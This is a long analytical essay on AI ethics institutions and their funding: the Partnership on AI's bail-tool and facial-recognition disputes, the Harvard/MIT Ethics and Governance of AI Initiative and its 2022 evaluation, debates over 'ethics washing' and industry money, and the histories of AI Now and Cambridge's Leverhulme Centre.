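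One member was the MIT Media Lab, where Rodrigo Ochigame was a graduate student researcher. He described the dispute that followed in his 2019 Intercept article, *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*. The draft statement listed "minimum requirements for responsible deployment", such as checks for biased data, training for users and evaluation once the tools were in use. Ochigame and three colleagues objected that this treated the tools as acceptable once repaired. Their own research had led them to oppose the tools altogether.

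Their reason was that the tools learn from records of arrests, convictions and imprisonment, which depend on where police patrol and whom they stop, as well as on who commits crimes. If police arrest people in one neighbourhood more often for the same behaviour, a tool will give people who live there higher scores, and collecting more data of the same kind does not correct this. Courts will then detain more of these residents, and a coalition of community groups warned that this would feed back into later records.

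One colleague wrote in an internal email that the draft would "validate the use of" risk assessment by presenting its problems as technical. Another complained that the ACLU and MIT made the Partnership look legitimate, although "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI." This was an exaggeration, since non-profits held half the seats on the board, but those seats gave them no way to make a company change its products.

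In December the group urged Joichi Ito, the lab's director, to withdraw the lab publicly from the Partnership and form a rival alliance. Ito kept the lab in the Partnership, but he told a hedge fund manager that its members "water down stuff we try to say" about such tools. In January 2019, according to Ochigame, Ito and Suleyman discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing", and both said their original intentions had been nobler. Neither man responded to The Intercept's requests for comment.

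The Partnership published its final text on 26 April 2019 as a report on the use of the tools across the United States. The main change, which Ochigame dismissed as a "meek concession", was that staff had added that many experts thought nobody could justly be detained because of a score alone, without an individual hearing. The published text was stronger than his account suggests. The Partnership on AI's *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019) advised policymakers either to avoid using the tools in decisions to incarcerate people or to find ways to meet ten requirements, which it described as largely unfulfilled. Alice Xiang, a researcher at the Partnership, said that no available tool met them, according to VentureBeat's *Algorithms aren’t ready to automate pretrial bail hearings*.

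The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* also deals with the problem of police records. It distinguishes accuracy, which is how well a tool's predictions match its data, from validity, which is how well they match the real world. A tool can predict arrests accurately and still predict crime poorly. The report also discusses what policymakers should compare the tools with. Supporters often compare them with judges' decisions, but most people the Partnership consulted preferred to compare them with other possible reforms, which might reduce detention more cheaply or with less harm to civil rights.

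The Partnership presented the report as a summary of views widely held among AI researchers. Between 30 and 40 member organisations contributed, but the report did not represent the views of any individual member. Members could not agree on whether a better tool might one day justify detaining someone without an individual hearing, so the report left that question open. The MIT group had already said that no tool could. It is hard to tell how much the group's objections changed the text, because the description of the draft comes from the group itself.

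A year later the Partnership on AI took a firmer position on one tool in a post titled "Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used". Federal prisons were using PATTERN to help decide whom to release early during the pandemic. S.B. 10 never took effect, because California's voters rejected it in November 2020.

The dispute also raised the question of whether the Partnership had kept its promise not to lobby. Lyons had told Congress in April 2018 that the Partnership was "not a lobbying organization" but a resource for policymakers. Ochigame accepted that the Partnership's statement might not legally count as lobbying. But staff had set out to influence how a state implemented a bill, which is hard to reconcile with the founders' announcement. The promise was probably a mistake, since an organisation with useful advice about a law should be able to offer it.

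Ochigame also made a point that the stronger final text does not address. None of the big companies in the Partnership sold pretrial tools, so they lost nothing when the Partnership criticised those tools. All five founding companies worked on facial recognition, which had a much larger market. He saw this as part of a wider pattern in which company money steered AI ethics away from legal bans.

### Access Now's resignation

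Access Now, an international digital rights group, announced its resignation from the Partnership on 13 October 2020, about a year after joining. Facial recognition was one of its reasons. In *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it had warned that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and needed binding safeguards.

In its letter, Access Now wrote that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking. It had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society regularly. Members also disagreed so deeply that the resulting documents were of little use to an organisation with firm positions. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that allows mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership would not support one.

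The Partnership had published educational material on facial recognition without saying whether anyone should use it. Lyons defended this in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), saying the Partnership was not always in the best position to take a stance and chose its subjects case by case. She said that changing industry practice was slow and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. As signs of progress, she said that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in the fake video contest and that the work on fairness had influenced several companies, which she would not name.

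Two years is a short time, and Lyons may have been right that some companies had changed. But outsiders could not check unnamed examples, and a company can enter a contest without giving up any business. The Partnership could hardly have agreed on a position on facial recognition, because the ACLU was campaigning for bans while Amazon and Microsoft were selling the technology. A body that depends on agreement will find it hardest to give advice where its members' interests conflict most, even if the public needs advice there. Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to American police in June 2020, during mass protests and without a request from the Partnership.

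VentureBeat also named Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation as members in 2020. None of them is on the partner list in the 2025 annual report, although the ACLU, the AI Now Institute and the civil rights group Upturn still are. The list does not explain the absences, but the Partnership now has fewer members with a record of campaigning for bans.

### From guidance to measurement

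The Partnership kept growing after Access Now left. In 2024 it had 128 partners in 16 countries. Its annual report for 2025 lists 13 new partners, a first steering committee for Europe, and a council of outside researchers to advise on the quality and independence of its work. Rebecca Finlay is now chief executive. Jerremy Holland, director of AI research at Apple, chaired the board in 2025.

In 2025 staff also began to track what companies disclose about the effects of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* set out four practices and more than 70 examples of how organisations follow them. The Partnership's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) measured progress on these practices at 13 providers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and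 DeepSeek. According to Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya wrote the transparency report after reviewing more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, and divided the four practices into 19 activities.

| Practice | Progress by the leading providers | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on how people use the models | Significant | Limited or moderate; the report's two summaries differ |
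| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and violations of company policy | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing feedback from users | Moderate | Moderate |

Pratt and Tanjaya found that the public knew more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. Providers that host their own models can publish such information without exposing individual users. But the public still did not know how common harms and serious incidents were. Providers reported child sexual abuse material, for example, but not how often people misused the models in other ways. They had warned of risks to entry-level jobs but had published no research on the abuse of workers in their own supply chains. They measured environmental effects in different ways, which made the results hard to compare.

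These findings were unflattering to the companies, and seven of the 13 providers were on the Partnership's 2025 partner list: Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The bail report, by contrast, had criticised products that the founders did not sell. However, the grades cover groups of providers, so they do not show which company did badly. They also measure progress since 2025, so a provider that disclosed almost nothing that year could make good progress and still disclose very little.

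In July 2026 the Partnership announced two further projects at a meeting in Geneva, held alongside the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance. By then it had more than 150 partners in over 20 countries. The Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) describes the first project, the Global AI Progress Hub, as a public tracker where organisations can share their actions and the results. The second is an annual report that will assess whether those actions produce real-world results. The Partnership calls this assessment independent.

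### Does measurement answer the critics?

The MIT group had thought that respected non-profits made the companies look responsible without gaining any power over them. Access Now added that it had seen no change in the companies' behaviour. Measurement could address Access Now's criticism by showing whether behaviour has changed, but it addresses the MIT group's only if a bad result has consequences for the company.

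The tracker alone is unlikely to do either. Organisations choose what to enter, so a company can list its training courses and leave out a product that caused harm. Publishing a favourable selection on a respected non-profit's website could make the legitimacy problem worse. The annual assessment is more promising because it can cover what the companies left out.

Outsiders have already gone further in one respect, by scoring named companies so that customers and journalists can compare them. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that transparency about foundation models fell in 2025, after improving the year before. That finding covers more than the effects the Partnership studied, so both results can be right. Still, the fall suggests that publishing scores does not by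 itself keep companies transparent.

Interviews for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts* (2025) help explain why. Companies often gave low priority to disclosing details such as where their data came from and who moderated content, unless disclosure helped people adopt a product or satisfied a regulator. Only the developers can report these details reliably, so an outside assessor depends on their cooperation. The Partnership may have an advantage, because companies may share more with an organisation they helped to found. That benefits the public only if the Partnership publishes what it learns. Pratt and Tanjaya themselves warned that new laws and voluntary commitments were making more disclosure private.

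So far, measurement has given critics better evidence but has not resolved their objections. The Partnership could make its assessment more convincing by grading each company by name, including its funders, and by making membership depend on the results. But expelling a founder would risk some of the assessment's funding, and a company that left could continue as before, whereas a regulator can fine companies whether or not they want to be members.

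## The Harvard and MIT Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, 2017 to 2022

In January 2017, less than four months after the Partnership on AI launched, a group of private donors announced a fund for AI ethics that became known as the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. The fund contained no company money, whereas the Partnership gets about half of its money from companies. The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society were the Initiative's "anchor institutions", and it remained active until 2022.

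The donors wanted social scientists, philosophers, lawyers and faith leaders to help shape AI alongside engineers and companies, according to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). In their proposal, the two centres said that people who designed AI systems had little contact with people who studied those systems' effects on society, and that a small group of experts understood systems that would affect a large and mostly uninformed public. They hoped to reduce both problems.

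### Who paid and who received the money

Etulain, Barry and Horváth of Caribou Digital, a research and advisory firm, evaluated the initiative in 2022. By their count, it raised $26 million. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and Luminate, an organisation founded by the Omidyar Group, each gave $10 million. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave $1 million. The donors had announced $27 million, including $1 million from the investor Jim Pallotta, whom the evaluators do not list. The Miami Foundation managed the money, and about $23.3 million of it went to 39 organisations in three ways.

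| Way of giving | Awards | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the two anchor institutions | 5 | $14,482,436 | 62% |
| Network grants, to organisations the director and the anchors already knew of | 29 | $8,093,448 | 35% |
| Challenge grants, from an open call on AI and the news in 2019 | 7 | $750,000 | 3% |

The Berkman Klein Center received $8.3 million over three years and the Media Lab $6.2 million over two. Five other Harvard programmes won separate grants worth about $1.3 million, which brings the two universities' share to about 68%.

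Unlike the Future of Life Institute in 2015, the Harvard and MIT initiative awarded only 3% of its money through open competition. Its director, Tim Hwang, who had previously led Google's public policy work on AI, chose projects together with the anchors. They made decisions quickly and without an overly formal process, which the evaluators call a "Silicon Valley mindset". This suited a subject that was changing every few months, but it favoured people the organisers already knew and gave the anchors, the two largest recipients, a say in who else received money.

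Academic institutions received 80% of the funds, and their projects varied widely. The Media Lab used its Moral Machine to ask people around the world how a driverless car should choose between harming different people in a crash. The Data Nutrition Project designed a label for datasets, like those on food, and reported that none of the major dermatology datasets it assessed was representative of people's skin colour. Researchers at the University of Regina tested ways to stop people sharing false news. Outside universities, the initiative gave $750,000 to start The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, and $500,000 to the Massachusetts branch of the ACLU. It also helped pay for a conference on algorithmic fairness.

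### The evaluation of 2022

The Miami Foundation hired the evaluators in August 2021. They read more than 200 documents, mostly grantees' proposals and reports, and interviewed 30 people, 25 of them grantees. They also sent a survey to 37 grantees, but only eight answered. The initiative had never written down how its grants were supposed to bring about change, so the evaluators had to reconstruct its goals.

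They counted over 250 publications. In a random sample of 45 academic works, a third had at least 100 citations and nearly a third had five or fewer. Fourteen of the 39 grantees gave examples of informing decision-makers in government or companies, and ten linked specific changes in policy or practice to their work. Seven grantees (18%), which had received 6% of the money, reported nothing beyond outputs such as papers and prototypes.

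The evaluators criticised the initiative for funding few organisations outside the United States. They counted six, two each in South America, Britain and Asia. They seem to have overlooked the University of Regina, which is in Canada, but even seven would be few for a programme with international ambitions.

People disagreed about whether the initiative had created a community. One interviewee said that a community "definitely exists", while another said that computer science and social science had never properly come together. A survey respondent from the fairness conference called the wider field "a morass". The organisers had promised a "common roof" for researchers, campaigners and industry, but they made no official effort to bring the funded projects together, and the two anchors did not keep working with each other. The number of people and organisations working on AI ethics clearly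 grew, but the field was growing elsewhere too, so the evaluators could say only that the initiative had "added fuel".

### What self-reported evidence can bear

Grantees have good reason to claim influence when they write to a funder, and the evaluators interviewed only two organisations outside the initiative. The evaluators acknowledged that they had inferred most of the examples or heard them from grantees, and that nobody had measured the effects. Grantees' reports are good evidence that a meeting took place or that someone built a tool, but much weaker evidence that a grant changed a law or product. Some of the ten claims of policy change have better support than others.

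| Grantee | Change it linked to its work | Support for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Internet Institute | Amazon added a test for bias to a tool for its cloud customers | Amazon publicly credited the institute's research |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group | Courts backed defendants who challenged software used against them | A New Jersey court case cited its work |
| ACLU of Massachusetts | Towns and cities banned government face surveillance | The votes are public; the ACLU's share of the credit is its own estimate |
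| Mozilla Foundation | Twitter and Pinterest banned political advertising | Mozilla itself said direct attribution was difficult |
| A Harvard programme on law and armed conflict | The Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons | The programme's own account |

The "one in four" figure could also be too low. Some grantees had signed confidentiality agreements with technology companies, and others feared that talking about their influence would end a useful relationship. A researcher at Regina said companies hardly ever tell anyone which advice they have taken. One grant of $20,000 did not require a report at all, so the lack of a report does not prove that a grant failed.

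The figure also counts each grantee once, whether it received $8.3 million, like the Berkman Klein Center, or $125,000, like one newspaper. It therefore cannot show whether the 62% of the money that went to the anchors achieved more than it would have elsewhere. To find out, the funders would have needed to set measures at the start, as the evaluators recommend for similar programmes.

### Ochigame's argument from inside the Media Lab

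In December 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame, who had objected to the Partnership on AI's draft on California's bail bill, published a broader argument in The Intercept. He claimed that talk of "ethical AI" was "aligned strategically" with a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable limits. Ochigame had worked for 14 months in Joichi Ito's AI ethics group. Ito directed the Media Lab and decided how to spend much of the initiative's money. Ochigame left in August 2019, when Ito admitted taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Ito later resigned. The scandal prompted Ochigame's article, but his argument does not depend on it.

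Ochigame distinguished three levels of regulation for a technology:

- No legal regulation: companies follow ethical principles if they choose to.
- Moderate regulation: the law encourages or requires technical adjustments that do little harm to profits, such as tests for bias.
- Restrictive regulation: the law limits or bans the technology's use.

His first premise was that technology companies accept voluntary principles and moderate rules but oppose bans. Large companies may even prefer moderate rules to none, because they can afford compliance specialists and smaller rivals cannot. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that required testing.

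He then argued that most well-funded research on ethical AI supports the options companies can accept. If the problem with a facial recognition system is that it makes more mistakes with dark-skinned faces, the obvious remedy is a more accurate system. That remedy does not help someone who objects to police scanning faces at all, and more accurate scanning may leave them worse off.

His last premise was that companies paid for conferences and research centres, and that current or former technology executives ran many of the centres. He also said that Cynthia Dwork, whose work on fairness helped to found the field, had told him she had long cared about discriminatory advertising. She said her managers at Microsoft encouraged the research because the company was building an advertising system and wanted it "free of regulatory problems".

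Ochigame argued that companies could shape a field through what they chose to fund and promote, whatever the individual researchers intended. He thought Dwork's intentions were honest and that some of the research was "useful and nuanced", especially in the humanities and social sciences.

The premises support the conclusion that much of this research suited the industry, but give less support to his stronger claim that a corporate lobby "conjured" the field. Research on fairness was under way years before the initiative, whose donors were foundations and wealthy individuals. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board, but Pierre Omidyar, whose organisation gave as much as Hoffman did, also funds The Intercept.

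Ochigame recognised this difficulty in 2018, when he told Ito that if tens of millions of dollars from such donors did not allow the lab to take a bold position, he did not know what would. He described Ito as often raising moral concerns with executives, but in a friendly way, because he was also asking them for money for MIT or for his own investment funds. This may explain the difficulty, because the hope of future money can make an institution cautious even when its present funding is independent.

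### The grantees who won legal limits

The evaluation shows that some grantees campaigned for the restrictive laws Ochigame wanted, which makes his thesis harder to apply to the initiative as a whole. The ACLU of Massachusetts used its grant to hire a lawyer, Emiliano Falcon-Morano, to work on policy and statewide public education for the "Press Pause on Face Surveillance" campaign. Etulain and colleagues credit the campaign with contributing to eight local bans, though the ACLU mentioned seven in its survey answer. In October 2021 Boston's council also voted unanimously to oversee the city's use of surveillance technology. The bans apply to governments and not to private companies, but Ochigame had used such bans as his examples of restrictive regulation.

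The Electronic Frontier Foundation, another grantee, was part of a long campaign for a New York City law, passed in 2020, that requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology they intend to use and to let the public comment. The requirement is binding, though milder than a ban.

Researchers at the anchor institutions also helped write a letter urging the Massachusetts legislature to study the drawbacks of pretrial risk scores more thoroughly, and legislators changed a bill in line with the advice. The Berkman Klein Center also lists "Interventions over Predictions", a paper on such scores by Ito, Harvard's Jonathan Zittrain and three Media Lab researchers. A fund that existed only to protect the industry would probably not have paid for such critical work.

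But Ochigame's claim was about the *majority* of well-funded work, and the ACLU's $500,000 was about 2% of the initiative's spending. All the advocacy groups together received 5%. A fair test of the claim would sort the 250 publications by the kind of regulation they support, and nobody has published such a count. The grants show that some of the money went to opponents of the industry, but not how typical those opponents were.

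### The dispute over "ethics washing"

Ochigame's article became a standard text in the debate over ethics washing, and *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022) reprinted it. Green describes the first reactions. Some readers thought Ochigame had ignored the many scholars and activists who use ethics to expose harm. Others, including the internet scholar Safiya Noble, endorsed the article. Ruha Benjamin, who studies race and technology, said that many critics of the industry did not describe their work as "ethical AI".

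The two sides were partly arguing about the definition of AI ethics. The charge of ethics washing is unfair to much of the field if AI ethics includes everyone who studies or resists the harms of AI, a definition that covers the ACLU's campaign. The charge is more plausible, but applies to fewer people, if the term covers only work that companies and their partners promote as AI ethics. Green leans towards Ochigame's view. He compares tech ethics to large companies adopting a weaker version of a social movement's demands, which wins them some of its supporters without requiring them to give up any power.

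Green's most direct evidence comes from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Commission's expert group on AI. Only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists. Metzinger's task was to draft "red lines" that AI should never cross, but he says industry representatives wanted a more positive vision and had them removed. The European Union nevertheless passed a binding AI Act in 2024, which prohibits some uses of AI, though weak guidelines may have delayed such a law.

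*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) distinguishes ethics washing, which concerns a company's public image, from "ethics suppression", in which a company's ethics team loses its influence when competitors are moving fast, even if its staff are sincere. Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team, shows why the distinction is useful. Google had objected to a paper they co-wrote on the harms of large language models, which were central to its business. The team was not just for show, because its work was real enough to cause a conflict.

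Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, found that OpenAI's public documents are mostly about safety and risk, and use little of the ethics vocabulary of academics and campaigners. This suggests that a company can leave the older ethics debate behind by talking about something else. But word choice alone cannot show whether OpenAI meant to avoid scrutiny, since some of its founders had worried about catastrophic risks from the beginning.

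### How much industry money reaches academics

The best-known figures on the funding of AI ethicists come from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which searched the websites of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for ties to 14 large technology companies. Of the 49 professors who had published on AI ethics since 2015, 33 gave enough information about their own grants. Nineteen of the 33 (58%) had received a grant or award from one of the companies. Including student fellowships, internships and past jobs, 32 of 33 (97%) had some financial tie.

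If none of the 16 professors missing from the data had received a grant or award, the share would fall from 58% to 39%, and if all of them had, it would rise to 71%. The four universities are also among the richest in North America, so their staff may not be typical.

Among all AI professors with known funding at the four universities, the share with grants or awards was also 58%, and among all computer scientists it was 52%. The figures suggest that ethicists relied on the same companies as their colleagues, and give no sign that companies singled ethicists out. Unlike their colleagues, though, ethicists had the job of judging those companies.

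Abdalla and Abdalla compared this with tobacco companies, which paid for large amounts of health research after the 1950s. Industry lawyers refused to fund proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive, which the public learned from documents released in lawsuits. No comparable documents exist for technology companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla said they could not prove any intention to manipulate. They thought money would influence research anyway, because people who need grants choose questions that funders like. They noted that Google had used similar reasoning when it questioned critical research by a group funded by its competitor Oracle.

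Studies that count papers instead of people produce lower figures. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Judging by the acknowledgements, companies had funded about 10% of those published from 2018 to 2022. The two results are compatible because a professor who once had a Google fellowship counts as tied to the industry for life in the first study, while a later paper by that professor with only public funding does not count as company-funded in the second.

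Acknowledgements can also leave out many industry ties. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 articles in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals against public records. About half had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that were covered by the journals' disclosure rules, but only a fifth disclosed a tie anywhere in the article. Ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms work. This fits the worry that company money draws attention to users' behaviour and away from product design, though the study could not prove that it caused the difference.

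The initiative also funded research on misinformation, including the work at Regina. Its money came from outside the platforms, yet the Regina team reported active collaborations with Google, and it advised TikTok on an experiment whose results TikTok never shared with the team. Even with independent funding, researchers need access to a platform to test whether a warning reduces false posts.

Conferences depend on companies as well. Google sponsored the fairness conference in each of its first three years, which critics saw as a conflict of interest. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (Wang, 2026) found that 168 of 172 leading conferences had corporate sponsors at some point between 2000 and 2024, so sponsorship was normal for the discipline. But it is more troubling at a conference where speakers assess the sponsors' products. In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), one participant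 warned that companies could adopt parts of the research and gain "a false sense of legitimacy", while others wanted to find a way for good industry researchers to contribute.

Abdalla and Abdalla favoured cutting financial ties between academics and companies, or at least severely limiting them, because disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. Cutting ties would be expensive. In 2019 Amazon and the US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for a single programme on fairness in AI, nearly as much as the Harvard and MIT initiative awarded in five years. Researchers who gave up company money would also lose access to data and systems, so Abdalla and Abdalla wanted laws forcing companies to let unaffiliated academics study them.

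## Two research institutes: AI Now in New York and the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge

The AI Now Institute in New York takes no money from companies, a policy Abdalla and Abdalla recommended to academics. But its founders worked for Microsoft and Google when they opened it in November 2017. About a year earlier, the University of Cambridge had opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with £10 million from a British charity. AI Now's founders worried about what companies and governments were already doing with AI, whereas the Cambridge centre came out of research on threats to humanity's survival.

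### AI Now's start at a White House workshop

In 2016 the Obama administration ran four workshops on the future of AI. The New York event, on 7 July, followed workshops in Seattle, Pittsburgh and Washington, D.C., as GeekWire reported. Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who had founded Google's Open Research group, chaired it. A hundred experts met privately during the day and joined a free public event in the evening, according to the AI Now Institute's *2016 symposium*. They discussed inequality, labour, healthcare and ethics, looking five to ten years ahead.

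NYU School of Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium on implications* (2016) quotes Crawford's main questions, including who would benefit most from AI and "who gets to decide how these systems work". She represented her employer at the symposium, according to Microsoft's *Recap* (2016).

The two women lost their partner in the White House when President Trump took office. Their next symposium included "Governance Gaps Under Trump" as a topic, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Symposium* (2017). That November, they opened a permanent institute at New York University. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* names six of the university's schools and the ACLU as partners. The founders told Quartz they planned to hire somewhat fewer than 100 researchers at first. The institute now lists 21 people, including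 fellows and advisers.

The new institute had four themes: bias and inclusion, labour and automation, rights and liberties, and safety and critical infrastructure. "Ethics", one of the four subjects in 2016, was no longer on the list. The change was small, but it mattered because nobody can enforce a company's own ethical principles the way courts can enforce rights.

### Company ties

AI Now began with close ties to the companies it studied. Crawford and Whittaker kept their jobs at Microsoft and Google, and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman sat on the advisory board. The AI Now Institute became an independent organisation in mid-2022 and accepts no corporate donations. It promises that no funder or affiliated institution, "past or present, corporate, foundation-based, or educational", dictates its findings. This wording suggests that companies once funded it, but the statement includes no names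 or amounts.

Whittaker's own break with Google came earlier. Belfield describes how 20,000 of the company's employees and contractors walked out for a day in November 2018 over its handling of sexual harassment. Whittaker helped to organise the protest. In April 2019 she told colleagues that Google had said she would have to give up her work at AI Now to stay. Google denied punishing her for the walkout, and she left in July 2019.

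Foundations now fund AI Now's work, and the Ford Foundation describes the institute as a grantee. An institute that depends on foundations may choose subjects they like. But the Ford Foundation does not sell facial recognition, so AI Now can call for a ban on the technology without threatening its funder's business.

### From ethics to law and market power

In June 2019, Whittaker explained the institute's approach to Congress using the example of an automated system that Arkansas used to decide how much home care chronically ill patients would receive (*Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*, 2019). An error gave many of them far too little, and some could not get food or turn over in bed to prevent sores. The patients got help only after Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and had the system examined. No published principle would have given them the access to the system that the lawsuit did.

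Her second case was a Brooklyn landlord's plan to install facial recognition at the entrance to his buildings. The tenants found out because the buildings had controlled rents, so he needed permission from a state agency. AI Now's Rashida Richardson wrote to the agency in support of the tenants, and the landlord dropped the plan that November. Whittaker pointed out that tenants in buildings without controlled rents might have learned of such a plan only after the landlord had signed the contract. Like Ochigame, she argued that perfect accuracy would not solve the problems of facial recognition, because using AI to monitor and control vulnerable people raises deeper questions of justice.

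Whittaker then turned to market power. She said the main techniques behind modern AI had existed for decades, but much more data and computing power had since become available. Only a handful of companies had enough of either, and most start-ups rented computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. If she was right, regulators who examined one product at a time would never address the underlying problem, which was that so few companies controlled these resources.

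The success of OpenAI and Anthropic counts partly against this argument, since both began as small newcomers and now compete with the companies that dominated in 2019. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) answered in *Artificial Power*, AI Now's main report of recent years, that Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic. Newcomers can become very large, but so far they have needed an established company's data centres to do so.

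In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, invited AI Now's leaders to advise it on AI. Its chair at the time was Lina Khan, a leading critic of monopolies. In 2023 AI Now published "Zero Trust AI Governance", a framework that asks lawmakers to act without relying on companies' goodwill. Sarah Myers West, now one of AI Now's two executive directors, noted that OpenAI asked for regulation only of models above a threshold that would have excluded everything it was already selling.

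By January 2026 Whittaker, who now runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, had rejected the word "ethical". According to Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026), she told an audience at Davos that it was "a dog whistle" for treating problems as an afterthought. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, also on the panel, wanted governments to treat AI companies like drug companies, which must show that a product is safe before selling it. Whittaker thought the underlying problem was the data and infrastructure monopolies. The two proposals are compatible but imply different first steps for a government, since safety tests could leave a monopoly intact and breaking one up would not make any particular chatbot safe for children.

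### AI Now's work in 2025 and 2026

*Artificial Power*, which Brennan co-wrote, argued that people should stop asking whether ChatGPT is useful and ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. It described AI as a technology that employers, landlords and governments mostly use on people who cannot refuse it. It also called the AI boom a bubble and said that "no profit-making use cases exist yet, or are even on the horizon".

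The financial claim has held up poorly. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, although it returned to a loss in the third, according to Fortune's November 2026 coverage of its accounts. AI systems have also become far more capable than the report's emphasis on "fatal technical flaws" suggested. But Brennan and colleagues wrote that their argument about power held whether or not the technology worked well, and a more capable system may well give its owner more power.

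In the report, Brennan and colleagues placed great hope in competition law. The US government had proved that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising, and was asking a judge to make the company sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 the judge declined to order the sale, partly because he thought AI chatbots had begun to compete with Google's search engine. The FTC lost its case against Meta two months later. The Google ruling gives some support to Brennan and colleagues' warning that big companies would use AI as cover to stay unregulated, though the judge may have been right about the competition.

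AI Now has since put much of its effort into state and local politics. Its co-executive director Amba Kak testified to Congress in May 2025 against a proposed ten-year ban on state enforcement of AI laws. That November the institute published research on the weakening of nuclear safety rules to supply power for AI. In April 2026 it released a guide for local campaigners and officials who want to limit data centres. Slides from the AI Now Institute (2026) list the guide's options, including bans, temporary pauses, zoning rules, limits on noise and energy use, and an end to tax breaks. The guide also grades existing local rules from "very strong" to "cautionary", so towns can copy wording that has worked elsewhere.

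On 19 October 2026 AI Now and the media organisation More Perfect Union held a "People's AI Assembly" in New York. Yildirim (2026), in *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium*, reported that the queue stretched around the block. Mayor Mamdani said there that he would urge the state's governor to sign a bill on data centres. The governor had already paused new projects that use more than 50 megawatts, and the bill would lower the limit to 20. Khan also spoke, and rejected AI companies' requests for exemptions from competition law to coordinate on safety. Opposition to data centres had spread across the country by then, so it is hard to tell how much AI Now influenced New York's policy, if at all.

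The institute's staff have also become outspoken critics of claims that AI will cause human extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, called such claims "fear-mongering" in September 2026 and said the unreliability of AI in life-or-death settings worried her much more. Their position is almost the opposite of the worry that led to the Cambridge centre.

### A ten-year grant for Cambridge

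In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a charity that funds research, awarded Cambridge £10 million for a centre on AI. The university had prepared its proposal with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Huw Price, a co-founder of that centre, became the new centre's first director. The University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that the new centre would place existing concerns about high-level AI "in a broader context", alongside autonomous weapons and responsible development.

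The Leverhulme Centre's partners were Imperial College London; the University of California, Berkeley, where Stuart Russell taught; and Oxford, through Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom said the money would let his institute expand its own research, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015). The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* no longer lists Oxford as a partner, and Bostrom's institute has closed.

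The grant was unusual in both size and length. Price wrote in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* that it would provide core funding for ten years. The largest award in the Future of Life Institute's competition had been worth about a tenth as much and lasted three years, with a review each year. A centre with ten years of funding can hire a historian or philosopher whose first book will take four years to write.

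The Leverhulme Centre opened on 19 October 2016 with a speech by Stephen Hawking. Its first projects, listed in Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility*, ranged from the regulation of autonomous weapons to the problem of giving machines human values. Another project compared kinds of intelligence. In 2019 its researchers ran a contest called the Animal-AI Olympics, in which programs looked for food in a simulated arena. The organisers based the tests on animal experiments and kept them secret so that entrants could not train their programs on them. For example, a program might have to work out that food still exists after it rolls behind a wall, which many young animals can do but a program that beats the world champion at Go may not be able to.

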